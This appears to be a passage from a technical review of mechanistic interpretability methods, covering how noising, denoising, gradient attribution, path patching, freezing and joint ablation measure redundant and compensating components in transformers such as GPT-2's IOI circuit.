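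Compensation gives the interaction the opposite sign to the PIE, so the interaction is positive when the PIE is negative. For example, the negative name mover L10H7 writes against the right answer, with a PIE of −1.614 and an NIE of −1.249. Its interaction is +0.365 because the rest of the model offsets some of the harm.

These figures are averages. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the PIE varies across prompts by more than its average size, so a head's redundancy on one prompt may be very different from its average.

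Ranking by PIE instead would put L9H9 back at the top, but it would move other heads down. The induction head L5H5 has a PIE of 0.020 and an NIE of 1.082. All nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads rank in the top 26 under noising, but only L5H5 does under denoising. These heads help the model detect a repeated name. The corrupted prompt contains no repeated name, so restoring one of these heads doesn't restore the rest of the chain it depends on.

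### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe these patterns as three kinds of gate, according to how a receiving component combines its inputs. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs any one of them, and an ADDER gate sums them. For one of two inputs that are each 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, the scores are:

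| Gate | NIE (noising) | PIE (denoising) | INT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| ADDER | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Noising misses the inputs to an OR gate because it corrupts them one at a time, and the input that still has its clean value is enough to preserve the output. Denoising misses the inputs to an AND gate because it restores them one at a time, and the output can't recover while the other input is still corrupted.

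Circuit search methods differ in how they handle an OR gate. A greedy search such as ACDC removes connections one at a time and leaves the unimportant ones out for the rest of the search. Removing *A* doesn't change the output, so *A* stays out. Removing *B* as well makes the output collapse, so the search keeps *B*. The resulting circuit contains only one of the two detectors, and which one depends on the search order. A gradient method that scores every connection with all the others intact finds neither. Chen and colleagues confirmed both results in a one-layer toy transformer whose OR gate computes 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This equals min(1, *x*), so their OR gate is the parallel toy network.

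They then searched for an IOI circuit in GPT-2 small twice, once by noising and once by denoising. They labelled a connection AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising found it, and ADDER if both did. Almost all the OR connections into a component came from heads with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. The AND connections usually came from heads with different functions. For instance, an induction head needed input from both a duplicate-token head and a previous-token head.

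This is good evidence that some of the circuit's heads are interchangeable, but the labels depend on where each search stops. A term in an ordinary sum that falls just short of the noising cut-off will look like an OR input. Chen's team tried to limit these errors by giving the two circuits equal numbers of connections. The team also reports that removing a single OR connection barely changes the output, but this adds little evidence because it chose those connections partly because noising missed them.

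These experiments patch individual connections, so they are more likely to detect parallel detectors than reactive backups. If a researcher cuts only the connection from *A* to the output, a reactive *B* still receives *A*'s clean value and stays off. The output therefore falls, and *A* looks like a term in a sum. Patching *A* as a whole would instead make it look like an OR input with no partner, because *B* scores zero under both noising and denoising.

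In every task Chen's team tested, ADDER gates contributed more to the output than AND or OR gates did. If this holds more widely, single ablations give fair estimates of importance for much of a circuit but badly wrong ones for particular parts.

### When the output measure saturates

A researcher can turn an ADDER gate into an OR gate by choosing a different output measure. Take the earlier example of two detectors that each add 4 to a logit difference, and suppose both are silent in the corrupted run. For either detector, the scores are:

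| Output measure | Both active | One removed | Both removed | NIE | PIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.9997 | 0.982 | 0.5 | 0.018 | 0.482 | −0.464 |
| Log probability | −0.0003 | −0.018 | −0.693 | 0.018 | 0.675 | −0.657 |

Measured by probability, each detector's score is about 27 times as large with denoising as with noising. Using log probability doesn't help, because the log probability of the right answer also levels off as the model becomes confident. The same is true of the loss used in many experiments, which is the negative of this log probability.

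Some redundancy remains when the measure is linear in the logits. On the Greater-Than task, Vaidvanathan and colleagues compared the average logit of the correct endings with that of the incorrect ones. Ablating MLP layer 1 of GPT-2 small lowered this difference by 0.374, and ablating MLP layer 2 lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. The conversion to probabilities can't be responsible, because this measure never makes it. But layer 2 comes after layer 1, so the extra loss could come from either saturation or a reaction. (In larger groups, three or more components can interact as well.)

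### Gradient estimates at a plateau

Testing every component separately is expensive. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for a prompt of 1,024 tokens in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, and each would need its own run. Attribution patching replaces all these runs with an estimate from the slope at the clean run:

$$NIE \approx (M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{corrupted}})\cdot \frac{\partial Y}{\partial M}\Big|_{\text{clean}}$$

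Here *M* is the component's output. Two forward passes and one backward pass give an estimate for every component at once.

The gradient estimate fails when the output curve is nearly flat at the clean run's value. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives an example in which the output is 1 − *e*<sup>−5*x*</sup>. Lowering *x* from 1 to 0 reduces the output by 0.993, but the slope at 1 is only 0.034, so the gradient understates the effect by a factor of 29.

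Suppose two detectors each supply half of *x*. Removing both lowers the output by 0.993, while removing one lowers it by 0.075. The gradient estimate for removing one is 0.017. This estimate has two errors, because the gradient underestimates the effect of noising, and noising underestimates how much the detector can contribute. A better approximation corrects only the first error. In the parallel toy network, the slope at the cap and the NIE are both exactly zero, so the gradient predicts the noising result correctly, but that result is misleading.

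One of two corrections that Kramár and colleagues proposed in March 2024 deals with attention weights that have levelled off near 0 or 1. It recomputes the softmax exactly after replacing a query or key, and uses the gradient only for the steps after that. This removes an approximation error, but it doesn't help when two positions carry the same information, because the exact effect of removing either one alone is also zero.

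Their other correction, GradDrop, deals with cancellation. A component may raise the output directly and lower it by a similar amount through later components, so a small error in estimating either effect can outweigh the net effect. GradDrop blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates, with a small adjustment for the number of layers.

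GradDrop can expose a component whose loss later components would offset, but not one hidden by saturation. In the reactive toy network, the output's slope with respect to *A* is 1 directly and −1 through *B*, which adds up to zero. Blocking the gradient through *B* leaves only the direct part, so GradDrop gives *A* a score of 1. In the parallel toy network, *A*'s score stays at zero because the flat cap lies between *A* and the output whichever layer is blocked.

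In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of three neurons that the plain gradient had missed. Two of them had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, and the third had no direct effect. Kramár's team judged their estimates by how well the estimates predicted the effects of noising. They acknowledge that noising itself gives less weight to a component when later components compensate for its loss, so their evaluation could miss other important components.

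### Averaging the slope along a path

Later methods use integrated gradients, which averages the slope at several points between the clean and corrupted values. With enough points, this recovers the full 0.993 in the exponential example. *EAP-GP* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) examined one connection in GPT-2 small on the IOI task and found that the slope was close to zero in the first and last fifths of a straight path. Its method uses the model's gradients to choose each step, with the aim of avoiding flat stretches. This improved faithfulness, meaning how closely the selected circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour, by up to 17.7% on individual datasets.

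Whether averaging helps with redundancy depends on what changes along the path. In the parallel network, if only *A* falls from 1 to 0, *B* keeps the output at its cap, so the slope is zero throughout and *A* scores 0. If *X* falls instead, *A* and *B* fall together and the output drops below its cap halfway along, so each scores 0.5 and the two scores add up to the whole effect. In the reactive network, moving *X* also gives *A* a score of 0.5, but *B* still scores 0 because its value is the same at both ends of the path.

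Neither method gives credit to a component that is inactive at every point where the slope is measured. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) illustrates this with the function ReLU(*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> − 2), which is zero unless its inputs sum to more than 2. A backup with such a threshold has zero slope in the intact model, and its average slope is also zero along any path that never crosses the threshold.

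*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports that, once training had converged, components with higher attribution patching estimates tended to have smaller measured patching effects, so the paper used integrated gradients instead. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does without corrupted prompts and ranks components by the gradient directions that paraphrases of a prompt share. This makes the ranking depend less on a particular pair of prompts, but the gradients still come from the intact model, so a detector on a plateau would probably still score low.

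### Fourteen times the damage

*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) reports a case in which a gradient measure gave redundant components high scores. Ye trained ten small four-layer transformers to sort numbers and tested them on longer sequences than those used in training. The measure was the size of the loss gradient with respect to a component's weights, which differs from attribution patching. Its rank correlation with the damage from ablating each component averaged only 0.27.

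Ye calls components with large gradients and small ablation effects "Gradient Bloats". Ablating one lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points, but ablating a model's Bloats together lowered it by 43.8 points. Ye describes this as 14 times the damage expected from the individual results.

That ratio compares the joint loss with the average single loss, but it should compare it with the sum of the single losses. Ye counted 35 Bloat heads across the ten models, or 3.5 per model. If each joint ablation covered about that many, the single losses would add up to roughly 11 points, and the joint loss would be about four times the sum. This is still a large interaction, but it varies a great deal between models. In one model the joint loss was 14 points and the average single loss was 9, so the interaction may have been absent or even reversed.

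Ye concludes that gradients overvalue these components. The joint ablation is evidence against this, because it shows that the group matters and that single ablations undervalued its members. Ye also proposes that the members compensate for one another. The result doesn't establish this, because Ye counted a sequence as correct only if every number was in the right place, and that score can stay high after one ablation and collapse after several even without compensation.

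### Ablating the shared cause

A researcher who suspects redundancy can avoid the bias it causes by intervening further upstream. In the toy networks, setting *X* to 0 removes the signal that both *A* and *B* depend on, which shows the full effect but not how much each component contributes.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues show why the total effect of changing the prompt can't be divided neatly between a component and its bypass. The total is the sum of the component's PIE, the effect through its bypass alone, and the interaction. For *A* in the parallel network, this is 1 + 1 − 1. *A* and the bypass can each produce the whole effect alone, so the −1 removes the double counting. It belongs to *A* and the bypass jointly, and any rule for splitting it, such as giving each detector half, is a convention that the experiment can't confirm.

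This biases rankings towards components upstream of the redundancy. In the IOI circuit, the S-inhibition head L8H6 ranks first by NIE (1.214), and the induction head L5H5 ranks second. Both help determine where all the name movers attend, so changing either one affects every name mover. L9H9 writes more of the answer than any other head but ranks twelfth, because the other name movers and the later heads remain when it is ablated. The top of a noising ranking can therefore consist mostly of shared causes, with the detectors they drive far below.

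### Patching and ablation can disagree without redundancy

A large patching effect and a small ablation effect look like evidence of redundancy, but the two experiments may simply have changed the component by different amounts. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves this for an idealised model in which several components add to a score and the sign of the score decides the answer. Suppose component *i* contributes *u*<sub>i</sub>(*x*) to the score on input *x*. Copying its value from input *P* into a run on input *Q*, and deleting it from that run, change the score by

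$$\text{patch:}\;\; u_i(P) - u_i(Q), \qquad\qquad \text{delete:}\;\; -u_i(Q).$$

The effect of patching depends on the contrast between the two inputs, while the effect of deletion depends only on the component's level on *Q*, so neither effect bounds the other.

In Khemais's example, two components each contribute 1 on *P* and −0.5 on *Q*. The total scores are 2 and −1, so the two inputs get different answers. Patching either component from the run on *P* into the run on *Q* raises the score on *Q* by 1.5, to 0.5, which flips the answer. Deleting either component from the run on *Q* raises the score by only 0.5, to −0.5, so the answer stays the same.

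Khemais attributes the disagreement between deletion and patching to redundancy, since the remaining component still supports the original answer after a deletion. But the contributions to the score add exactly, and nothing saturates or reacts before the final decision. On the dose scale, where +1 leaves the signal intact and −1 reverses it, the deletion is a dose of about +0.33, which only weakens the signal, and the patch is a dose of −1. The two experiments would have agreed if the researcher had used the same replacement value in both and measured the score instead of the decision.

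Real networks depart from this idealised model because changing a head also changes what later layers compute. Khemais tested the theory with 39 ablations on small transformers trained on a synthetic task. The idealised model's predictions got worse as the measured interaction grew, with a rank correlation of −0.83. The threshold that seemed to cleanly separate the model's successes from its failures in the first 14 ablations did not hold in the other 25.

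## Path patching and freezing

A researcher can freeze later components by holding them at their clean-run outputs while ablating an earlier one. This shows how much damage the ablation does when later layers cannot respond to it. Freezing is a form of path patching, in which a changed value travels along chosen connections in the network while all other connections keep their original values.

### Changing what one path carries

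Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, gave the general form of the method. Their example is a network with two layers, *f*<sub>0</sub> and *f*<sub>1</sub>, each of which adds its output to the stream:

$$G(x) = f_1\big(f_0(x) + x\big) + f_0(x) + x$$

The input reaches the output along four paths: straight through, through *f*<sub>0</sub> only, through *f*<sub>1</sub> only, and through *f*<sub>0</sub> and then *f*<sub>1</sub>. Suppose a researcher suspects that *f*<sub>1</sub> makes no use of what *f*<sub>0</sub> writes. The experiment goes like this:

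1. Run the network on a reference input *x*<sub>r</sub> (the clean prompt) and a counterfactual input *x*<sub>c</sub> (the corrupted prompt), and store the output of *f*<sub>0</sub> from each run.
2. Recompute *f*<sub>1</sub>, giving it the counterfactual output of *f*<sub>0</sub> and the reference value of everything else.
3. Keep the reference output of *f*<sub>0</sub> on its other connection, which leads straight to the final sum.
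4. Compare the result with the ordinary output on *x*<sub>r</sub>, and average the difference over many pairs of inputs.

The patched output is

$$f_1\big(f_0(x_c) + x_r\big) + f_0(x_r) + x_r.$$

Only the connection from *f*<sub>0</sub> to *f*<sub>1</sub> carries a counterfactual value. The layer *f*<sub>0</sub> appears twice with two different inputs, which never happens in an ordinary run. To allow this in any network, Goldowsky-Dill's team gives each component that uses a shared value its own copy of the computation that produces it. Every path then starts from its own copy of the input, so the researcher can feed *x*<sub>c</sub> to any set of paths and *x*<sub>r</sub> to the rest.

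When they test several paths at once, they use the same counterfactual input *x*<sub>c</sub> for all of them, partly because several components may compute the same thing in parallel. If three components compute the same function *f* and a later component averages their outputs, a single *x*<sub>c</sub> gives that later component *f*(*x*<sub>c</sub>), which it could also receive on a real input. If each path used a different counterfactual input, it would receive an average that may not match the value of *f* on any input.

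Path patching can score a hypothesis about which paths matter. The score is 100% if replacing the inputs to all the other paths leaves the output unchanged, and 0% if the output changes as much as it does under the baseline hypothesis that none of the paths under study matters. In a two-layer transformer, the simplest account of how two induction heads work scored 28.2%. Adding paths it had left out raised the score to 73.5%.

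A high score shows that the chosen paths are sufficient for the behaviour, but not that they are the only paths that produce it. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a behaviour decided by a majority vote among identical components, where any set of paths that includes a majority gets a perfect score. The same is roughly true of correlated detectors that feed a saturating reader. In the parallel toy network, the hypothesis that only the path through *A* matters scores 100%, and so does the hypothesis that only the path through *B* matters. On a number-completion task in GPT-2 small, keeping the paths through eight of the 144 heads scored 98.0%, but some of the other 136 heads may duplicate what those eight do.

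### Which components stay frozen

Wang and colleagues had introduced a simpler form of path patching for the IOI circuit. It measures how much a sender head affects the output through a chosen receiver, which is either an input to a later head or the final residual stream:

1. Run the corrupted prompt and store the output of every head.
2. Run the clean prompt and store those outputs too.
3. Run the clean prompt again with the sender at its corrupted value and every other head frozen at its clean value. Record what the receiver now gets.
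4. Run the clean prompt a last time with that recorded value at the receiver, let everything after it recompute, and measure the logit difference.

When the receiver is the final residual stream, path patching measures the sender's direct effect on the logits. But Wang and colleagues froze only the attention heads. The MLP layers and normalisation were still recomputed in step 3, so the "direct" effect includes any compensation from them. McGrath's team found that MLP layers supplied nearly all the compensation for one layer of the Chinchilla model, so leaving them unfrozen can change the result substantially. Two studies can therefore report different direct effects for the same head because they froze different components.

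### The gap between the total and the direct effect

Let *L* be the loss of output when a researcher ablates *A* and everything later recomputes, and let *L*<sub>F</sub> be the loss when a set *F* of later components stays frozen. The amount that the responses of *F* restored is

$$C_F = L_F - L.$$

If *F* contains every component after *A*, then *L* is the size of *A*'s total effect, *L*<sub>F</sub> is the size of its direct effect, and *C*<sub>F</sub> is the net compensation. The subtraction isolates this compensation because the two runs differ only in whether the later components could respond.

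Here are the results for the two toy networks and the mixed one. In the mixed network, *B* writes 0.3 in the clean run and 0.8 without *A*. The clean output is 1 in all three networks.

| Experiment | Parallel | Reactive | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate *A*, let *B* recompute: output | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Ablate *A*, freeze *B*: output | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Gap *C*<sub>F</sub> | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Remove *A* from *B*'s input only: output | 1 (no such connection) | 2 | 1 |

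The gap is zero in the parallel network because *B*'s output didn't change, so a zero gap doesn't rule out redundancy. In the mixed network, the gap doesn't include the 0.3 hidden by the cap.

In the last row, path patching changes only the connection from *A* to *B*. If cutting such a connection raises the output, as it does in the reactive network, that suggests a reactive backup or a component that suppresses the answer. In the mixed network, the cap hides the rise.

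The gap can also be zero when later components respond. Suppose *A* contributes 1 directly, and when *A* is ablated, a later relay's contribution falls by 0.5 and a backup's rises by 0.5. The total loss is 1 whether or not the later components are frozen. Freezing only the backup raises the loss to 1.5, and freezing only the relay lowers it to 0.5, so freezing them separately reveals both responses.

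### The recanting witness

In the reactive and mixed networks, *A* affects the output both directly and through *B*. To separate these routes, we must give *A* one value for the output and another for *B*. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, worked out when experiments can determine the effect of one variable on another along particular paths. Experiments cannot do this when a variable, called a recanting witness, lies both on the path of interest and on a route that bypasses it.

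Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure, which affects the heart both directly and through the kidneys. Isolating the direct effect would require exposing the heart to the lowered pressure and the kidneys to the original one. No trial can do this, because each patient has a single blood pressure. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) replaces such impossible combinations with effects that a future randomised trial could test, and proves that the two approaches are closely linked except when there is a recanting witness.

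Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues point out that the residual stream creates this structure around every component of a transformer, because earlier information always reaches later layers both through the component and around it. Unlike in a trial, though, a researcher working on a network can give two downstream components different values of the same activation, and so can compute the effect along a path exactly.

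Researchers still may not be able to divide the total effect among the paths. In the mixed network, removing *A* from *B*'s input has no effect if *A* still reaches the output directly, but raises the output by 0.5 if it doesn't. The value of *B*'s response is therefore 0 or 0.5, depending on which connection the researcher cuts first. In the reactive network, the order makes no difference because the reader adds its inputs. Cutting one connection lowers the output by 1 and cutting the other raises it by 1, so the total effect is zero.

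### Combinations that no input produces

Freezing can put a network in a state that no input would cause. A negative name mover frozen at its clean output keeps subtracting from the logit of "Mary" at full strength after the name movers are ablated. The logit then falls further than it would if the negative head could respond. The extra fall measures how much that response helped, but the total fall is a poor prediction of what happens when the name movers are ablated without freezing anything else.

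More seriously, a mismatched combination may disrupt later components for reasons unrelated to compensation. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studies a transformer that classifies jets, the sprays of particles from a collision. Copying the clean output of any one of four heads into a corrupted run gave a negative score, which the paper attributes to an inconsistency between that head and the rest of the run. The evidence is weak, because the scores are divided by a clean-minus-corrupted difference of only −0.068, so even the largest score, −2.95, corresponds to a change of about 0.2 in the logit difference.

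Choosing a counterfactual close to the reference reduces the problem. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues prompted GPT-2 small with text such as "The organization estimates that 50-", and the model put 88.1% of its probability on a number. Corrupting the input to one head with random noise lowered this to 82.5%, while using the head's value from a prompt with a different number left it at 88.0%. But even if the replacement value for *A* is realistic, combining it with a frozen *B* may not be, so a freezing experiment needs its own control.

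### Testing one candidate at a time

To find out whether a particular component *B* compensates for *A*, a researcher can do the following:

1. Run the clean prompt and store *B*'s output.
2. Ablate *A*, let everything recompute, and record both the loss and *B*'s new output.
3. Ablate *A* again with *B* frozen at the stored output, and see whether the behaviour falls further.
4. Repeat step 3 with comparable components in place of *B*.

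If the behaviour falls further than it does with the control components, *B*'s response was making up part of the loss. If it falls less, *B* was passing on *A*'s signal. If it falls by the same amount, the result is harder to interpret, so it helps to have recorded *B*'s output. If that output didn't change, *B* didn't compensate, though it may still be a parallel detector. If it did change, the reader may be saturated, or another backup may have compensated when *B* couldn't respond, in which case the researcher has to freeze both backups together to see the loss. Versions of this test have already been useful on the backup heads of the IOI circuit.

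### Control heads in an astronomy model

*A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (Zhang, Bietti and colleagues, 2026) used both path patching and freezing on AION-1, a transformer trained on astronomical data. The study examined how the model predicts a galaxy's redshift, the stretching of its light by the expansion of the universe. Most of the benefit of giving the model images as well as brightness measurements depended on one attention head, head 3 in the first block. Among the dustiest fifth of galaxies, ablating that head lowered *R*<sup>2</sup>, the share of variance in redshift that the predictions explain, from 0.863 to 0.754.

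The researchers wanted to know whether a few later heads relayed this effect. They screened all 144 heads with a gradient estimate, ablated the five highest-ranked outside the first block, and kept four as candidates. They then used path patching to remove head 3's output from the input to one later head, while leaving it in the input to all the others. Over the whole test set, cutting the connection to any one candidate reproduced at most 7.1% of head 3's effect, compared with at most 0.16% for eight control heads.

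The cuts greatly changed the receiving heads' outputs, by 0.79 to 1.05 times the size of the clean output in candidates and 0.49 to 0.79 times in controls. So even a large change in a later head is poor evidence that it relays or repairs anything. That depends on whether the change affects the prediction.

Cutting one connection at a time can miss what several heads do together, so Zhang, Bietti and colleagues also ablated head 3 with all four candidates frozen. They reported the fraction of the loss that freezing removed:

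$$M = 1 - \frac{\text{loss with the heads frozen}}{\text{ordinary loss}} = -\frac{C_F}{L}$$

A positive *M* means the frozen heads had been passing on the damage, and a negative *M* means they had been compensating for it. In the dustiest galaxies, *M* was 0.030 for the candidates (95% interval −0.006 to 0.064) and −0.041 for four control heads in the same blocks (−0.051 to −0.032).

The candidates therefore relay very little of the effect. The interval for the control result excludes zero, and taken alone it would suggest that the control heads compensate for about 4% of the loss. Zhang and Bietti's team uses this result as a reference for how much freezing disturbs the computation. But they chose these heads because the gradient estimate gave them almost no importance in the intact model, and a dormant backup would get a low estimate too. The 4% could be a side effect of freezing or a small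 amount of real compensation. Repeating the test with many random sets of four heads would show whether −0.041 is typical. Neither test measures total compensation for head 3, because the MLP layers and all the other heads could still respond.

Another head in the same block, head 1, would be a good candidate for a freezing experiment. It carries more information about a galaxy's spatial extent than any other head in the block, and the model uses spatial extent, yet zeroing head 1 changed *R*<sup>2</sup> by less than 0.002 in every group of galaxies. The other eleven heads carry much of the same information and can't respond to head 1, because they run in parallel with it. The small effect therefore looks like parallel redundancy, but later blocks might also have compensated. Ablating head 1 with those blocks frozen would test whether they did.

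### States that single patches never reach

Patching a head that changes the logit difference by 0.5 may have a different effect once an earlier head has also changed. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows why ordinary patching generally can't determine whether it does.

Let *A* feed a later component *B*, and summarise their outputs as two numbers, *a* and *b*, with clean values *a*<sub>0</sub> and *b*<sub>0</sub>. Suppose *B* responds to *A* along a straight line, *b* = *ma* + *c*. If a researcher patches *A* and lets *B* recompute, the pair (*a*, *b*) stays on that line. If the researcher patches *B*, then *a* stays at *a*<sub>0</sub>. The experiments therefore reach only two lines in the whole plane of possible states, and the term

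$$g = (a - a_0)(b - ma - c)$$

is zero on both of them. One could add any multiple of *g* to a theory of how the output depends on *a* and *b* without changing its predictions for any single patch.

Kadu and colleagues use "clamping" to mean freezing *B* while patching *A*, which keeps the pair (*a*, *b*) on a different line, *b* = *b*<sub>0</sub>. In the reactive toy network, ablating *A* takes the pair from (1, 0) to (0, 1) if *B* recomputes and to (0, 0) if it doesn't. On the clamped line, *g* equals −*m*(*a* − *a*<sub>0</sub>)<sup>2</sup>, which is zero only if *A* is unchanged or *B* doesn't respond to it. But clamping can't detect the term (*a* − *a*<sub>0</sub>)(*b* − *b*<sub>0</sub>), which is zero unless both components change from their clean values.

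These blind spots grow with the number of components. If the output can be any cubic polynomial in the components' values and the links between components are straight lines, single patches leave 30.0% of the polynomial's degrees of freedom undetermined for two components and 71.4% for five. Links in real models aren't exactly straight, and in 185 tests on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, every cubic term had some effect on single patches. But in 171 of those tests, the interaction predicted from the link showed up more than ten times as strongly, in mean square, when the researchers patched both components at once as when they patched one.

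Kadu and colleagues propose measuring the interaction directly from four runs. If *A*′ and *B*′ are replacement outputs, the contrast is

$$T = Y(A',B') - Y(A',B) - Y(A,B') + Y(A,B),$$

where unprimed letters stand for clean values and the researcher forces both outputs in every run. *T* is zero when replacing *B* has the same effect whether or not *A* has changed.

With ablation as the replacement, *T* is −1 in the parallel network, 0 in the reactive one and −0.3 in the mixed one. The freezing gaps for the same networks were 0, 1 and 0.5. *T* detects only saturation, because *B* can't react when its output is forced, while freezing detects only the reaction. Noising and denoising give only the total interaction, which is −0.8 in the mixed network. Using *T* and freezing together splits that total into −0.3 from saturation and −0.5 from compensation. The split is less clean in a real model,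 because components after *B* still recompute and their responses can contribute to *T*.

Kadu's team ran the test in the IOI circuit, with four S-inhibition heads as *A* and three name movers as *B*. Screening left 31 combinations of a head pair and a prompt, each tested with 256 joint replacements. In the median combination, the typical size of *T* (its root mean square) was 0.007 logits, or 2.62% of the name mover's typical effect. Individual replacements could give more, and the median of the largest values was 17.4%. A preregistered repeat on 24 new prompts also found small contrasts, below 1% of the full range of the name mover's effect for all eight sentence templates. That range is several times the typical effect, so 1% of it is several percent of the typical effect.

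The extra runs were necessary because a cubic formula fitted to single patches predicted *T* with a median error of 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for guessing zero. The researchers couldn't establish whether the contrast is larger for these pairs than for pairs with no known role in the task, because most of the control values were too close to numerical noise.

The result supports adding the effects of an S-inhibition head and a name mover, provided that the name mover's output is forced. But S-inhibition heads act mainly by changing where the name movers attend, and forcing the output excludes that effect from the test. The small contrast also doesn't show whether one name mover can compensate for the loss of another. Testing that would require the same four measurements on two heads that do the same job.

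## Joint and conditional ablation

Ablating a whole redundant set in one run prevents its members from masking each other's loss. A parallel detector no longer supplies the signal it was already writing, and a reactive backup can't compensate because the researcher has overwritten its output too. Ablating the pair therefore takes the output to 0 in both toy networks. The main difficulty is identifying which components to ablate together.

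### Splitting a joint loss into interactions

Let *L*(*M*) be the loss of output when a researcher ablates the set *M* and lets everything else recompute. For two components, the interaction is

$$I_{AB} = L(AB) - L(A) - L(B)$$

It equals 1 in both toy networks. (The four-run contrast *T* was zero in the reactive network, but here *B* can respond when the researcher ablates only *A*.)

A larger set has one interaction for every subset of two or more components. The general rule, called Möbius inversion, is

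$$I_T = \sum_{R\subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|R|}\,L(R), \qquad\qquad L(M) = \sum_{\emptyset\neq T\subseteq M} I_T,$$

where |*T*| is the number of components in *T*, and a set of one has *I* equal to its ordinary ablation loss. The alternating signs subtract whatever smaller sets already explain. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove this decomposition for noising several components at once.

Suppose three detectors each write 1 and the reader caps their sum at *c*:

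| Cap *c* | Loss: any one | Loss: any two | Loss: all three | Each pairwise interaction | Three-way interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

With a cap of 1, any single detector is enough, so a researcher who ablated every component and every pair would find no loss. The whole effect is in the three-way term. With a cap of 2, the pairwise interactions add up to 3, which is more than the full loss, and a negative three-way term brings the total back down. With a cap of 3, the detectors' effects add. A chain of reactive backups, in which *B* writes only if *A* is silent and *C* writes only if both are, gives the same numbers as the first row.

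Measuring every interaction among *n* components takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> runs, including one with nothing ablated, which is practical when *n* is small. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, ran all 1,024 combinations of ten heads from the IOI circuit. Doing the same for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small would take about 2 × 10<sup>43</sup> runs. Testing only pairs takes 10,296 joint ablations, and adding triples takes another 487,344, each repeated over many prompts.

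High-order terms are also noisy. A *k*-way interaction combines 2<sup>*k*</sup> measured outputs with plus and minus signs, so if each has an independent error of σ, the interaction has an error of 2<sup>*k*/2</sup>σ, or 32σ for ten components. *SPEX* (2025), which describes a method for finding interactions among a language model's inputs, gives this noise amplification as a practical reason not to estimate Möbius terms directly.

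A group of components can have a large effect without interacting. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examines vision-language models when an image conflicts with what the model learned in training. In Qwen-VL 7B, 21 heads promote the learned answer. Of the predictions that flipped when the researchers ablated all 21, 85.5% did not flip under any single ablation. Purely additive contributions could produce this percentage, which the paper treats as a measure of redundancy, because a prediction flips only once the total margin crosses zero. Single ablations did lower the margin, by 0.2 to 1.7 logits, so the heads may not mask one another's effects.

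### Why redundancy has two signs

Some papers use "redundancy" for the opposite result, a joint loss smaller than the sum of the separate losses, as Jain and colleagues did for two sycophancy heads. In *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, ablating two first-layer heads together lowered the logit difference by 0.73, while their separate losses summed to 2.24. The paper calls this pair the most strongly redundant. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) also interprets a joint effect about 24% below the sum as redundancy, for attention heads and MLP neurons in the medical language model AlphaMed-8B.

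The confusion probably comes from the difference between restoring components and ablating them. If the parallel network starts with both detectors missing, restoring the first raises the output by 1 and restoring the second adds nothing, so the joint gain is smaller than the sum of the separate gains. For two components, the interaction measured by restoring is always the negative of the one measured by ablating. Redundant detectors therefore have a negative interaction when restored and a positive one when ablated. Both papers carried the negative sign over to ablations.

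In an ablation, a negative interaction more often means that the components belong to one chain, so that breaking it a second time does little further damage. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found negative interactions, down to −0.503, in all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and an earlier head that supplies its information. The jet classifier's two heads are in the same layer, so they can't form a chain. But ablating at least one of them alone must have done damage of 1.12 or more, so ablating the other as well undid some of that damage.

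### Ablating random subsets

One way to avoid the full search is to ablate random subsets and fit a statistical model to the results. Suppose each component has an even chance of being absent, and take the three detectors with a cap of 1. When *A* is present, the output is always 1. When *A* is absent, the other two are both absent a quarter of the time, which makes the output 0, so the output averages 0.75. *A* therefore has an average effect of 0.25, although ablating it in the intact network does nothing.

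In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) fit decision trees to data of this kind and read the interactions off the trees. Their method relies on a pattern they observed when masking language models' inputs. When an interaction among several inputs was important, smaller groups of those inputs usually had important effects too. The three detectors fit this pattern when one averages over random subsets, even though all their lower-order Möbius terms are zero. In Llama-3.1-8B, the method let Butler and colleagues prune more attention heads than a model without interactions did.

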